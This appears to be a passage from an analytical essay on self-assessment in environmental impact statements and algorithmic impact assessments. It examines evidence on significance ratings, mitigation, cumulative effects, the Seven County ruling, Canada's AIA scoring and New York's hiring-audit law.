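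A numerical threshold can limit that freedom. If the assessors agree beforehand that copper above a certain concentration in the river is significant, they can't easily call a higher forecast insignificant. Clarke Murray, Wong and colleagues (2018), in *The Insignificance of Thresholds in Environmental Impact Assessment*, tested how well this works by scoring ten recent assessments from British Columbia. The assessors used thresholds for less than 10 percent of the valued components. Whenever a predicted harm exceeded a threshold, the assessors found a reason to call it insignificant.

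Sometimes they argued that the harm would cover a small area or not last long, that the river was already over the limit before the project began, or that the model that predicted the harm was uncertain. In other cases they used a less strict threshold instead.

Some of these reasons may have been good. A brief excess of copper in a hundred metres of stream may not matter much, and an assessor should be able to say so. But a threshold that is too strict in some places should be too lax in others, and an uncertain model can underestimate harm as well as overestimate it. If assessors were using judgement to correct crude thresholds, we would expect them to confirm at least a few of the exceedances as significant. That they excused all of them suggests that they leaned towards the builder.

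Hegmann (2019), in a critique also titled *The Insignificance of Thresholds in Environmental Impact Assessment*, objected that the paper defamed practitioners and would turn assessment into a scientific enterprise. He also objected that it overlooked how complex the work is and that regulators make their own independent assessment. Clarke Murray's team replied that the conflict of interest is institutional and doesn't require any practitioner to be corrupt. They have the better argument on complexity, since complexity would explain inconsistent judgements more easily than judgements that all go the same way.

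The dispute over regulators is harder to settle. The team found that 93 to 95 percent of the regulators' final findings on significance were identical to the builders', and took this as a sign that regulators depend heavily on what builders submit. Hegmann could reply that the regulators checked the work and found it sound.

A match that close is very weak evidence for or against the independence of the regulators' review, because findings of significance are so rare. Suppose the builder and the regulator each called 97 percent of harms insignificant and independently picked the other 3 percent at random. They would agree about 94 percent of the time, since 0.97² + 0.03² is about 0.94. Testing for independence would require looking at the few harms that either side called significant and checking how often the other side agreed.

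Ten assessments from one province are a small sample, and so few components had thresholds that there can't have been many exceedances to explain away. Singh and colleagues read a wider sample of 68 impact statements from British Columbia, California, the Mexican state of Veracruz, Brazil, England and Wales, Queensland and New Zealand, most of them begun between 2012 and 2015. The typical statement found only two significant harms from the project itself. All nine researchers on the earlier paper also worked on this one, and its ten British Columbian statements may be the same ones as in the first study, so it is more an extension of that study than an independent confirmation of it.

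Part of Singh and colleagues' data counts against an innocent explanation they raise for the low numbers. The explanation is that the prospect of an assessment may scare off the worst projects or force builders to redesign them, so that only fairly benign ones get as far as a statement. About a fifth of the statements rated harms both before and after mitigation. In those statements, assessors initially found 447 significant harms for which they proposed mitigation, or roughly 34 per project. After allowing for the mitigation, they rated 425 of these as no longer significant. So the assessors did see significant harms in these projects, and cleared the projects by assuming that the mitigation would work.

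Much of the proposed mitigation may well have worked, since engineers know how to control dust and noise. But the researchers found no statement that assessed both how effective its measures would be and how uncertain that was. In a typical statement, between 5 and 11 percent of measures were qualified by wording such as "where feasible", which left it unclear whether the builder would do anything at all.

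Assessors can leave out a lot of harm by treating mitigation as certain. Suppose a treatment plant would prevent $50 million of damage to people who fish downstream if it worked, but has a one in five chance of failing. The expected harm is still $10 million, and an assessor who assumes the plant will work records none of it. X made a similar assumption when it rated child sexual abuse material a low risk on the grounds that its controls were managing it.

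Acid drainage forms when air and water reach certain kinds of mined rock, and it can continue for decades or centuries after a mine closes. Singh and colleagues' sample included nine statements for mines with this risk. Eight covered only the short term, and most covered no more than four years after closure. All of them proposed ways to prevent or treat the acid, but the researchers cite reviews showing that such measures often fail without upkeep. Some of the people who would bear the later harm haven't been born yet, and the company may have sold the mine or gone bankrupt by the time it occurs. These findings fit the prediction that organisations rate slow harms less accurately than sudden ones.

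A builder also has an incentive that the returned share leaves out. It needs a permit, and a significant harm makes the permit harder to get, so the builder may prefer a mild rating even for damage it would later have to pay for. When Singh and colleagues collected their data, about 95 percent of the projects that had received a decision had been approved.

### Do the forecasts come true?

Ratings of significance depend on judgement, so a critic can always argue that the researchers' own judgement is at fault. Predictions about traffic or noise are easier to check. In *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000) used site visits, interviews and documents to compare 865 predictions for 28 British projects with what happened.

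They could check 488 of the predictions, or 56 percent. They judged 383 of those accurate or nearly accurate and 105 inaccurate. They could not check the other 377, mainly because nobody had collected the data, the prediction was too vague, or not enough time had passed.

About four-fifths of the predictions that could be checked were accurate or nearly so, which supports defenders of self-assessment, who expect builders to know their own projects. But the share for all predictions could be anywhere from 44 percent, if the 377 that nobody could check were all wrong, to 88 percent, if they were all right. Vague predictions are a particular worry because an assessor who expects harm has a reason to be vague. The audit also covered only projects that had received planning permission, so it can't show whether officials turned down others because of exaggerated forecasts of harm.

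Wood and colleagues found only six harms that the builders had failed to predict. This is probably the best evidence in the field that builders do not widely omit harms. But it applies mainly to effects that a visitor can see or a neighbour can describe. An audit of this kind would easily miss a slow decline in a fish population 50 kilometres away.

The audit doesn't establish bias, because it counts a prediction as inaccurate whether the harm was twice as large as forecast or half as large. EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, concludes from the few studies of accuracy that assessors seldom miss a harm completely but often predict too much or too little. We would expect errors in both directions when a difficult job is done imperfectly. EIANZ blames poor data, inexperience and the complexity of nature, as well as practitioners' conscious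 and unconscious bias. It adds that assessors tend not to admit how uncertain they are, partly because they want to appear confident and avoid challenge.

Assessments also forecast benefits, and the errors researchers have found in those forecasts favour the builder. In *Years late and millions short*, Collard, Dempsey and colleagues (2023) audited three coal mines in the habitat of endangered caribou in British Columbia. They used public documents, including financial reports, to compare the jobs and corporate tax revenue promised in the assessments with what the mines delivered. Only 59 percent of the jobs and 34 percent of the tax revenue materialised.

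The study measured only benefits, so it doesn't show whether builders understate harms. Corporate tax depends on profit, so a mine that pays a third of the expected tax has probably also made less profit than its owners expected. That shortfall looks like the general optimism about projects that also leads companies to underestimate their own costs. If the mines dug less coal than planned, they may also have produced less dust and dirty water than the assessments predicted.

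Even honest optimism can hurt outsiders, though, because some harms don't shrink when a project earns less than expected. Suppose officials approve a mine that will clear 1,000 hectares of caribou habitat, expecting $100 million in tax. The company clears the habitat at the start. If coal prices then fall and the mine pays only $34 million, the public has lost all of the habitat for about a third of the expected tax. Collard and colleagues note that officials often justify approval by saying that the benefits outweigh harms such as those to endangered species, so an inflated benefit can change the decision even when the assessment describes the harm accurately.

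Together, the audits that compare forecasts with outcomes show considerable error in predictions of harm but no clear bias in either direction. The evidence of bias towards the builder comes from the judgements about significance and mitigation, and from the three mines' promised benefits. A builder who wants a favourable assessment has less need to falsify the predicted amount of copper in the water if the assessors can call that amount insignificant.

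A test of unequal treatment would compare the builder's forecasts of harm to outsiders with its forecasts of losses to itself, and none of these studies does this. Collard and colleagues come closest because they examine tax revenue, which reflects the company's own profits. Completing the comparison would require checking the predictions about caribou for the same mines.

### Small harms that add up

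An assessment covers one project at a time, so it can be accurate in every detail and still miss serious harm from cumulative effects. These are the effects a project has in combination with other past, present and future activities.

For example, suppose the fish in a river can tolerate 10 kilograms of a pollutant a day, and assessors call a discharge significant only if it is more than 2 kilograms a day. A mine that adds 1 kilogram passes, and so do 14 other projects that each add the same amount. The river now receives 15 kilograms a day and the fish die, although each assessment was right about its own project. The same problem arises whenever each project's discharge is below the significance threshold but the total is more than the river's limit.

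Comparing each new project with current conditions makes this worse. The second project in the example doubles the pollution in the river, while the fifteenth raises it by only 7 percent. The fifteenth therefore looks less harmful, even though the fish are already in trouble by then. Some of the British Columbian assessors reasoned similarly when they excused a harm because the baseline was already over the limit.

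Combined effects can also differ from the sum of the separate ones. Two pollutants may do more damage together, which ecologists call a synergistic effect, or they may partly cancel out. Singh and colleagues found that only 4 percent of the 68 statements explicitly considered either possibility, while another 15 percent considered simple addition. More than half described a method without mentioning how effects might interact, and 28 percent reported results without explaining any method. The typical statement found no significant cumulative effects.

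None of the statements proposed extra mitigation for cumulative effects. Singh and colleagues suggest a fairly innocent reason, which is that a developer controls only the land it holds. The mine's owner can't tell the 14 other companies to treat their water. But the harm to people who fish is the same whatever the reason. They would also have difficulty recovering their losses in court, because each company could truthfully say that its discharge would have done no damage by itself. Each company therefore bears almost none of the harm.

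For decades, American regulations under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) defined cumulative effects to include the effects of actions by any other agency or person, as Paterson (2026) explains in *After Cumulative Effects*. Courts and regulators also told agencies not to split a large project into pieces that would each look minor. The definition was removed in 2020 and restored under President Biden. In 2025 the Trump administration rescinded all government-wide NEPA regulations, and it made the change final in January 2026. Farber (2026), in *What's Left of NEPA?*, considers the Act dramatically weaker than it was three years earlier.

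Some agencies have since narrowed their own reviews. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves gas pipelines, announced that it would stop analysing cumulative effects (Anchondo and Farah, 2026, *FERC slashes cumulative NEPA environmental reviews*). Its chair, Laura Swett, said that the analysis was not required by NEPA and wasted the time and money of staff and applicants. The commission was responding to a Supreme Court decision about a railway.

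### What an agency may leave out after *Seven County*

The railway was to run for about 88 miles and carry crude oil from the Uinta Basin in Utah to the national rail network, which would take it to refineries in Louisiana, Texas and elsewhere. The Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that licenses railways, prepared the impact statement. The Board acknowledged that the line would probably lead to more drilling upstream and more refining downstream, but it did not analyse the effects of either in detail. Objectors had raised the pollution that more refining would bring to communities on the Gulf Coast, which already had a lot of it. The people there were outsiders to the project, and most would never see the railway.

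In 2023 a federal appeals court found the statement inadequate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025), the court reasoned that the Board could refuse permission if the environmental harm outweighed the line's benefits, and that nobody disputed that the line was meant to expand oil production. It concluded that the Board had to consider the effects of that oil, even though the Board couldn't control drilling or refining.

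The Supreme Court reversed this decision in May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. All eight justices who took part agreed on the result, but for different reasons. Five held that NEPA does not require an agency to study the effects of separate projects, even foreseeable ones. An agency may draw a "manageable line" around the project in front of it, and courts should defer to any reasonable choice of where to draw it. The other three reasoned more narrowly that railways have to carry whatever lawful freight a customer brings, so the Board couldn't have rejected this railway because of the oil, and a study of the oil's effects could not have changed its decision.

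A sensible argument for the ruling is that if the agency that licenses a refinery studies its pollution, the railway's regulator may only be repeating the work, and it has no power to fix what it finds. But separate reviews may miss the combined effects. The refinery's regulator might see only a small expansion at an existing plant, and the drilling regulator might see only a few more wells. Nobody would then have to assess how the railway, the wells and the refineries together would affect the people living near them.

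How much an agency may now leave out is still disputed. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) reads the decision narrowly. An agency must still consider a project's own effects, including later or distant ones, and the Board was unusual in having so little power over what its railway carried. An agency that leases public land for oil drilling has a much broader duty to weigh the public interest, so on this reading it should still count the emissions from burning the oil. Paterson reads the decision more broadly, as making the test whether the agency regulates the source of a harm rather than whether the harm is foreseeable. His example is Keystone XL, the proposed pipeline from the Canadian tar sands. In 2014 the State Department estimated that tar sands crude causes about 17 percent more greenhouse gas emissions per barrel over its life than average American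 crude. He argues that under *Seven County* the department could have left that analysis out.

Courts have mostly taken the broader view so far. O'Connor, Schneider and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Latham & Watkins, found in *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that judges had repeatedly declined to require analysis of projects outside an agency's jurisdiction. The appeals court in Washington accepted that its 2017 ruling, which made the energy commission count emissions from power stations supplied by a pipeline, no longer stood. Another court held that the Forest Service could review a mine without evaluating a separate housing development. Judges have extended the same deference to environmental assessments, which are shorter and far more common than full statements.

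The decision makes it lawful to leave some harms out of an impact statement, but those harms are just as large. A researcher who found refinery pollution missing from a railway's statement could once have counted that as a failure by the assessor, but the omission may now be only a lawful choice about what to cover.

### Public comment and the courts

Environmental assessment lets outsiders object. When an American agency prepares a full environmental impact statement, it has to notify the public and take comments on what the statement should cover. In the railway case, the refineries' neighbours appeared in the record only because of this process, and the Board still chose not to study the effects on them in detail.

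In the sample that Singh and colleagues studied, builders or their assessors consulted political groups for 97 percent of projects and business groups for 88 percent, but community organisations for only 51 percent. Some communities may have had nothing at stake or chosen not to take part. Legal requirements seem to make a difference. In British Columbia and New Zealand, where the law strongly requires consultation with Indigenous peoples, assessors consulted them for every project in the sample. The groups consulted rarely had a say in the ratings. Assessors specified that outsiders' views had directly shaped the findings on significance only in statements from New Zealand. In five of these, teams of Māori stakeholders identified the cultural values at risk and assessed the harm to them.

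Objectors can also sue, but few do and most lose. Waters reports that about 39 NEPA cases a year reached the federal appeals courts between 2013 and 2022, and that agencies won about 80 percent of them. According to NAEP, the American association of environmental professionals, agencies won 12 of the first 13 appeals (92 percent) after *Seven County*. At the earlier rate they would have won 10 or 11, so it is too soon to say that the decision has changed their chances of winning.

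These numbers probably understate the courts' influence, because an agency that expects a lawsuit will write every statement more carefully. Schiff and Yates think this influence went much too far, and that some lower courts turned a duty to write a report into a powerful tool for defeating major infrastructure. Fear of lawsuits can make the documents longer without making their ratings more accurate.

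Lawmakers have since used impact assessment as a model for regulating algorithms, but most AI assessments have neither safeguard. A company that assesses its own chatbot or hiring software usually doesn't have to show a draft to the people it might harm or answer their comments. Those people often can't read the assessment, and they can rarely ask a judge to send it back because it left them out. The British audit was possible because 28 builders had put 865 predictions on the public record, and even then the researchers could check only a little over half.

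## Whose harms do AI impact assessments ask about, and what do completed ones record?

Impact assessments for algorithms are partly adapted from environmental ones. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) proposed them for public agencies that use software to help decide, for example, where police patrol or which school a child attends. Writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, they took the American environmental impact statement as one of their models. They accepted that such statements had not stopped environmental damage, but cited evidence that the process had made federal agencies more sensitive to environmental values.

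Under the proposal, an agency would assess its own system for bias and other harms to affected communities. It would also tell the public which systems it had or planned to acquire, invite comments, give outside researchers access, and let people challenge an inadequate assessment or a harmful use.

The agency would publish its assessment before it signed a contract, while it could still easily refuse the system. It would also have to assess systems it received as gifts. The data company Palantir had given the New Orleans police its analytics platform for free, which made the system less visible to the city council.

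Even a well-publicised assessment can measure the wrong thing. *Assembling Accountability*, a 2021 report by the American research institute Data & Society, distinguishes impacts, which institutions define in order to measure them, from the harms people suffer. With hiring software, the impact might be the difference between the error rates for men and women, while the harm is being unfairly turned down for a job. If the software wrongly rejects 10 percent of qualified men and 10 percent of qualified women, the difference is zero, even though 1,000 out of 10,000 qualified applicants have lost a fair chance.

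Software can also do harm when it works as its designers intended. Accurate facial recognition may discourage people from attending a protest, and an accuracy test won't detect that.

An organisation assessing harm to other people can easily end up counting only the costs to itself, as an example from city planning shows. In 2016 the city council of Menlo Park, California, had to decide whether to permit a large development, and its planners hired a consultancy to estimate the effect on the city's budget. The method measures effects on schools, street safety and jobs as money gained or lost by the city. That helps a council worried about its finances, but it counts the harm to a child in a crowded classroom only to the extent that the city pays to relieve the crowding.

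Data & Society recommends keeping the impacts that assessments measure as close as possible to actual harms. It also argues that voluntary audits do not make a company accountable, because the people who answer for the system also judge the answer.

### Seven instruments compared

Several kinds of assessment now cover AI. The EU's 2016 General Data Protection Regulation requires a data protection impact assessment when the use of personal data is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The EU's AI Act adds a fundamental rights impact assessment for public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. Lawmakers have postponed the start of this second requirement from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

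The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, and ISO/IEC 42005 covers how it assesses AI's effects on people. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American federal agency, publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Since January 2026, California's privacy regulator has required risk assessments from businesses that use personal data in certain risky ways. A White House memorandum of April 2025 requires federal agencies to assess AI that they class as "high-impact".

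| Instrument | Who counts as affected | Who rates | Who may see the result | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Clients and other individuals; separate questions cover staff and ecosystems | The government department | Anyone, because the department must publish it | The department's top official at Level III; the Treasury Board at Level IV |
| EU data protection impact assessment | Anyone whose rights and freedoms the use of personal data puts at risk | The organisation in charge of the data | The regulator, on request or if a high risk remains; publication is optional | The regulator, which can ban the use of the data |
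| EU fundamental rights impact assessment | People and groups likely to be affected where the system is used | The organisation using the system | The regulator; public bodies also enter a summary in an EU database | Nobody has to approve it, but the regulator can act against a dangerous system |
| ISO/IEC 42001 and 42005 | Individuals, groups and society | The organisation | Whoever the organisation chooses | Its own management; a certifier can only refuse a certificate |
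| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | People, communities, organisations, society and the environment | The organisation | Whoever the organisation chooses | Its own management |
| California's privacy risk assessments | California residents, including employees and job applicants | The business | The regulator, which receives basic information and can demand the full report | Nobody has to approve it, but the regulator can penalise breaches of the rules |
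| US federal rules for high-impact AI | People whose rights, safety or access to services the AI significantly affects | The agency, with a reviewer from outside the project | Mainly the agency; a public inventory lists the systems | The agency's own chief AI officer, who can also waive requirements |

In every row, the organisation rates its own system. The voluntary documents have the broadest definitions of who is affected. A company that follows NIST's framework can count harm to society and the environment, but nobody outside the company can make it do so. California's rules are binding but concern the privacy of the state's residents. The EU's fundamental rights assessment is binding and fairly broad but does not yet apply.

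There is also little agreement on method. *Roles of Standardised Criteria in Assessing Societal Impact of AI*, by Skoric, Ghebreab and Sileno, cites a review by Stahl and colleagues of 38 ways to assess AI's effects. Most covered effects on stakeholders, but the 38 differed in detail, procedure and the issues they addressed. The paper also describes a template for assessing the privacy risks of smart electricity meters. The template allows for both the organisation's financial losses and the individual's exposure when privacy is lost.

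### Scoring a benefits-fraud system in Canada

Canada's version is the easiest to examine because departments have to publish their results. It has been compulsory since April 2019, according to Kaye's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024). Officials answer 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. The percentage of those points they score determines the impact level, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Up to 25 percent is Level I (little or no impact), up to 50 percent is Level II (moderate), up to 75 percent is Level III (high), and above that is Level IV (very high).

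The level determines what the department must do. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a Level I system needs no outside review and no notice to the people it affects, while a Level II system needs both. At Level III, a human must make the final decision and the department's top official must approve the system. A Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

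Suppose a department builds a system that scores housing benefit claims by their risk of fraud. An investigator looks at the highest-scoring claims and can suspend payment. The case is invented, but *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2026) describes a real tool that identifies fraud risks in applications for temporary residence.

The example uses points from two forms that departments completed on an earlier version of the questionnaire, and it leaves out the newer questions. It shows how the scoring works, but such a system might score differently today.

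| Part of the form | Answers for the fraud score | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | Intense public scrutiny (3); vulnerable clients (3); slower service without the system (2) | 8 |
| Decision | Concerns social assistance (1) | 1 |
| Impact | Partly automated (2); involves judgement (4); likely reversible (2); brief (1); moderate effects on rights, dignity, health and finances (2 each); little effect on ecosystems (1) | 18 |
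| Data | Personal information (4), used in decisions about the same people (2); several sources (4); links to other computer systems (4); low security classification (1); federal control and collection (3) | 18 |
| Total | | 45 |

The total of 45 is 27 percent of 169, which puts the system at Level II. If officials had rated the effects on rights, dignity, health and finances as "little to no impact", each would have scored one point instead of two, and the total would have been 41, or 24 percent, which is Level I. Those four ratings therefore determine whether an outside expert reviews the system and whether claimants are told about it.

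Wrongly suspending a claim can also hurt people who never applied. The claimant's children may go without meals, a landlord may not get the rent, and investigators may look through a former partner's bank records. Officials could include these people in their ratings, because the relevant questions in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) are about "individuals", not only clients. But they would have to think of doing so themselves, because the questions about testing the system's performance, who suffers the most serious harm and how many people the system covers are all about clients.

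If the officials did count everyone and rated all four effects as very high, the total would rise from 45 to 53, assuming each step up the scale adds one point. That is 31 percent of the maximum, so the system would stay at Level II and the department still wouldn't need a human to make the final decision. A written explanation about the children or the landlord wouldn't change the score, because only ticked boxes earn points on the completed forms.

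The pattern extends beyond the borrowed points. In the current questionnaire, the impact section is worth at most 52 points, while the data section is worth 55. A system that scored every impact point and no others would reach 31 percent, which the tool rates as moderate impact. On the older forms, connecting to another computer system adds four points, while raising the effect on people's health from little to very high would add only three, under the same assumption about the scale.

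The data questions are a reasonable way to measure some harms to outsiders, since a system that combines many people's records can expose all of those people, but they measure harms such as hunger or eviction poorly.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also instructs officials who don't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. A team that has never studied what happens to claimants' children can therefore score lower than one that has studied it and found serious harm. Organisations already have little financial reason to investigate harm that costs them nothing, and this rule further discourages them from looking.

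Precautions can also lower the score. A separate set of 41 questions awards up to 77 points for mitigation, and a department that earns at least 80 percent of them may take 15 percent off its raw score. For example, a system with a raw score of 98 is at 58 percent, or Level III. With 62 mitigation points, its score falls to about 83, or 49 percent, which is Level II. The department then no longer has to have a human make the final decision. Only 10 of the 77 points are for consultation, so a department can get the full reduction without earning any points for consulting anyone.

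### What Canadian departments wrote

Departments were slow to submit assessments. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites a Globe and Mail report that only one had come in, from the Treasury Board. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* has since added others, including assessments of a mental health benefit for veterans and a check on travellers' proof of vaccination. The four assessments below show what a completed form can look like, though they are not a random sample.

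One completed assessment is Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, for a model that sorts requests to recalculate unemployment benefits. Staff face about 300,000 recalculations a year, and had over 1.7 million during the pandemic. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it the same. The department can then close the cases with no predicted change and have staff work on the rest.

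The model scored 30 points on the assessment, which put it at Level I. Eighteen of the points came from the questions about data. The five questions about harm to people and ecosystems added one point each, the lowest possible. Officials answered that they had consulted nobody outside the federal government, and that people who claim unemployment benefits are not particularly vulnerable.

The department's reasons don't establish that a low rating is right for this model. Officials explained the ratings for reversibility, rights and dignity with the same paragraph about reducing the backlog. They explained the ratings for health and ecosystems with the same sentence about letting staff concentrate on cases that need attention. A low rating may well be right anyway, because agents spot-check the closed cases and a claimant who asks about a file gets a proper recalculation.

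The explanation for finances is more informative. It gives the model's accuracy at identifying unchanged claims as 90 percent, and describes the worst case as the model marking a claim as unchanged when the claimant is owed more money. If one in ten closed cases is wrong, closing 100,000 cases would produce 10,000 errors, some of them underpayments. Officials rated the effect on individuals' finances as little or none, which could be true for the typical claimant. The form had no question about the number of people affected. The 2025 version has one about the proportion of clients the system covers, but the answer can be the same for a large programme and a tiny one.

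Claimants can get an error corrected by asking about it, but they may not know to ask, because at Level I the department doesn't have to tell them that it uses the model.

Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* covers an assistant that helps staff work through a backlog of errors in public servants' pay. The department named as clients both the staff who use the tool and the public servants waiting for their money. It rated the effect on health and well-being as moderate, but its explanation for this harm question describes a benefit to staff, who would have less dull work and more job satisfaction. For the people waiting to be paid, the department rated the financial effect as little or none and wrote about cost savings and better service. It explained its ecosystem rating with "N/A".

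The pay assistant had a raw score of 54, which the department reduced to 46 because the system had 38 mitigation points. A system that sorts work-permit applications had a raw score of 52 but only 35 mitigation points, so it got no reduction and ended up with the higher final score (Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada, 2023). Both systems were at Level II. The immigration department said it might keep the work-permit rules secret to protect the integrity of the immigration system. An applicant who wanted to dispute the assessment would then not know what the system does.

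A pilot that used AI to evaluate job candidates scored 33 points before mitigation and 28 afterwards on the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*. It was at Level I, so the department did not have to get an outside review or notify the candidates. The EU's AI Act classes software that evaluates job candidates as high-risk.

This does not prove that the four departments understated the harm, which would require an independent rating of the same systems. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) tells reviewers to start by checking the department's answers and confirming the impact level. But only systems at Level II or above need a reviewer, so a department that wrongly rates its system at Level I avoids the check meant to catch that mistake.

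When there is a review, the department chooses the reviewer and may pay them. Reviewers are expected to disclose conflicts of interest, which the department is responsible for assessing and mitigating. The department can reject the reviewers' recommendations. The guide recommends including people from affected groups where possible but does not require it.

### How companies assess their own AI

Most companies' assessments never become public, so the best evidence about them comes from the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that works with corporate privacy officers. Its report, *AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (Berrick, 2024), draws on a workshop, meetings and interviews involving more than 60 companies. The companies typically decide that a system needs an assessment, gather information about it, weigh its risks and benefits, and choose and test ways to manage the risks.

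Companies had trouble at each stage after the first. Many could not get the information they needed from the suppliers of their AI models. Many found it hard to anticipate the risks, partly because a general-purpose model has many possible uses. They also struggled to tell whether they had reduced a risk to an acceptable level, since some harms are subjective and have no standard measure. These difficulties probably distort ratings of harm to outsiders most, because a company is less likely to hear about that harm than about its own losses.

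A growing number of companies have merged AI assessments with their general risk management, and business risk managers increasingly ask for these assessments. An established risk team has experience and authority that a new ethics committee lacks, but the risk team may keep a severity scale that measures only the company's losses. Berrick mentions risks to individuals, businesses and society together, and says an assessment can reveal business risks such as employees entering intellectual property into another company's AI tool.

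The companies volunteered and spoke anonymously. Anonymity probably made them franker about their problems, though those willing to talk may have been better organised than most. The study describes how they carry out assessments but does not check their ratings against an independent estimate. It is therefore good evidence that companies find these harms hard to assess, but it can't show how much they underrate them.

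A completed assessment may also lower a company's legal risk. *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, a paper about the design of the Canadian tool, lists among the merits of impact assessment that it can be evidence of due diligence and so potentially limit liability. In the earlier model, that would lower the share of outsiders' losses that the company bears. This gives a company a reason to complete an assessment, but any assessment that looks careful provides much of the protection, whether or not its ratings are right.

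### New York City's hiring audits

New York City tried to avoid this problem by requiring an independent auditor. Under Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer that relies on software to score or screen job candidates must have had it audited for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the software. Candidates are outsiders here because the employer is the software company's customer.

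The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 50 percent of men and 40 percent of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. Data & Society warned about this kind of measure. The ratio can be 1 even for software that rejects good candidates of both sexes at random. The audit also omits age and disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a bad result can keep using the software unless doing so breaks another law.

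The law covers hiring software only if the software has enough weight in the employer's decisions, and the employer judges whether it does. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. As Wright and colleagues point out, a missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law, because outsiders can't tell whether the employer uses such software or has decided that the law does not apply to it.

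The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had received only two complaints about hiring software in two years. We would expect few complaints when rejected candidates don't know that software played a part.

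An independent auditor can't correct an omission if the employer decides whether to hire an auditor. Employers also have reasons not to publish results, because the fine is between $500 and $1,500 for each violation, while a published ratio of 0.5 could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit.

### The outsiders these forms miss

Canada's impact levels cover effects on communities as well as individuals. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat defines Level III, for example, partly by high impacts on "the rights of individuals or communities". But in the 2025 questionnaire, the questions that produce the rating are about effects on the rights, dignity, health and finances of individuals, not communities. Officials must describe the expected benefits to clients and to "Canadian society", but there is no matching question about harm to Canadian society.

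For instance, a fraud score might lead investigators to visit mainly one neighbourhood. Each visit could be brief and polite, with little effect on the person visited. The neighbourhood might still get a reputation for fraud, and eligible residents might stop applying. The department tests results only for its clients, so its tests would miss people who never apply.

A system can also affect people it makes no decisions about. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2025) describes a system that selects employers of temporary foreign workers for inspection. The employers are the subject of the assessment, but if the system misses an abusive one, the workers bear the harm. The current questionnaire includes a question about people whom a system wrongly includes or overlooks, but it covers the workers only if officials take "overlooked" to mean more than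 the employer.

AI impact assessments almost entirely leave out people further up the supply chain. Thomas, Roberts and colleagues (2024) argue in *The case for a broader approach to AI assurance* that assessments concentrate on harm to individuals at or after the point of use, and neglect the people who mine the metals for computer chips and those who label training data. More than 70 percent of the world's cobalt mining takes place in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where an estimated 40,000 or more of the miners are children. Companies have sent data labelling and the rating of AI responses to low-income countries, notably Kenya.

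Some companies report on such matters separately. Google published at least 17 sustainability reports in 2021. But Thomas and colleagues found that this kind of reporting paid little attention to harms from developing AI. They cite a study of Microsoft's sustainability reports, in which the company acknowledged that AI raised issues but included very little about specific harms from its own systems. Investors' standards don't make up for this, because they are traditionally based on financial materiality.

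Canada's form now has two questions about the environment, one about the decision and one about developing and running the system. The older answers, which included "N/A" and comments about staff workload, suggest that a question alone is not enough to get environmental harms recorded. These harms are also difficult to estimate. According to Thomas and colleagues, there is no agreed way to measure AI's carbon footprint, and research on its environmental effects has concentrated on energy and carbon and given less attention to water, mining and wildlife.

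People whom a system affects later are missing from the assessments for a different reason, which is that the rules don't cover the combined effects of several systems. The form includes a question about how long a decision's effects last, and departments must update their assessments on a schedule and when a system's function or scope changes. These measures help with harms that emerge slowly from a single system.

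Suppose a family's housing, tax and childcare benefits each depend on a separate fraud score that wrongly flags 2 percent of honest people. If the errors are independent, the family has about a 6 percent chance (1 − 0.98³) of getting at least one false flag, even though each department would accurately report a 2 percent risk. If the departments share their flags, one error could trigger the others, and the family could lose all three benefits at once. The same difficulty arises with the 15 projects that each add a small amount of pollution to a river.

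### The practical case for narrow forms

Despite these gaps, there are good reasons to keep an assessment narrow. Canada's directive is meant to make government decisions fair, and the person a decision is about usually has the strongest claim to a fair one. Officials also know who their clients are and can test a system on them, but they would have to guess at its effects on everybody else.

Broad questions may also produce bad answers. The official who completed the unemployment form, an economist, probably had no information about ecosystems and wrote about something else. A question about cobalt mines would have had a similarly poor answer. Intel, with over 19,000 suppliers in 100 countries, took more than four years to understand its own supply chain, according to Thomas and colleagues. A benefits office that buys a finished model could not trace the supply chain behind it.

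It would make more sense for the company that trains a model to assess the mining, labelling and energy use once. If 500 agencies buy the model, each could then assess only its own use of it. Thomas and colleagues favour a similar approach, with AI assessment as one part of a wider system of checks on companies' supply chains, but they found that the supply-chain checks are mostly immature or missing. Until those checks exist, an agency that uses a narrow form leaves the miners out altogether. Separate reviews of a railway and a refinery can leave out the people who live near both in a similar way.

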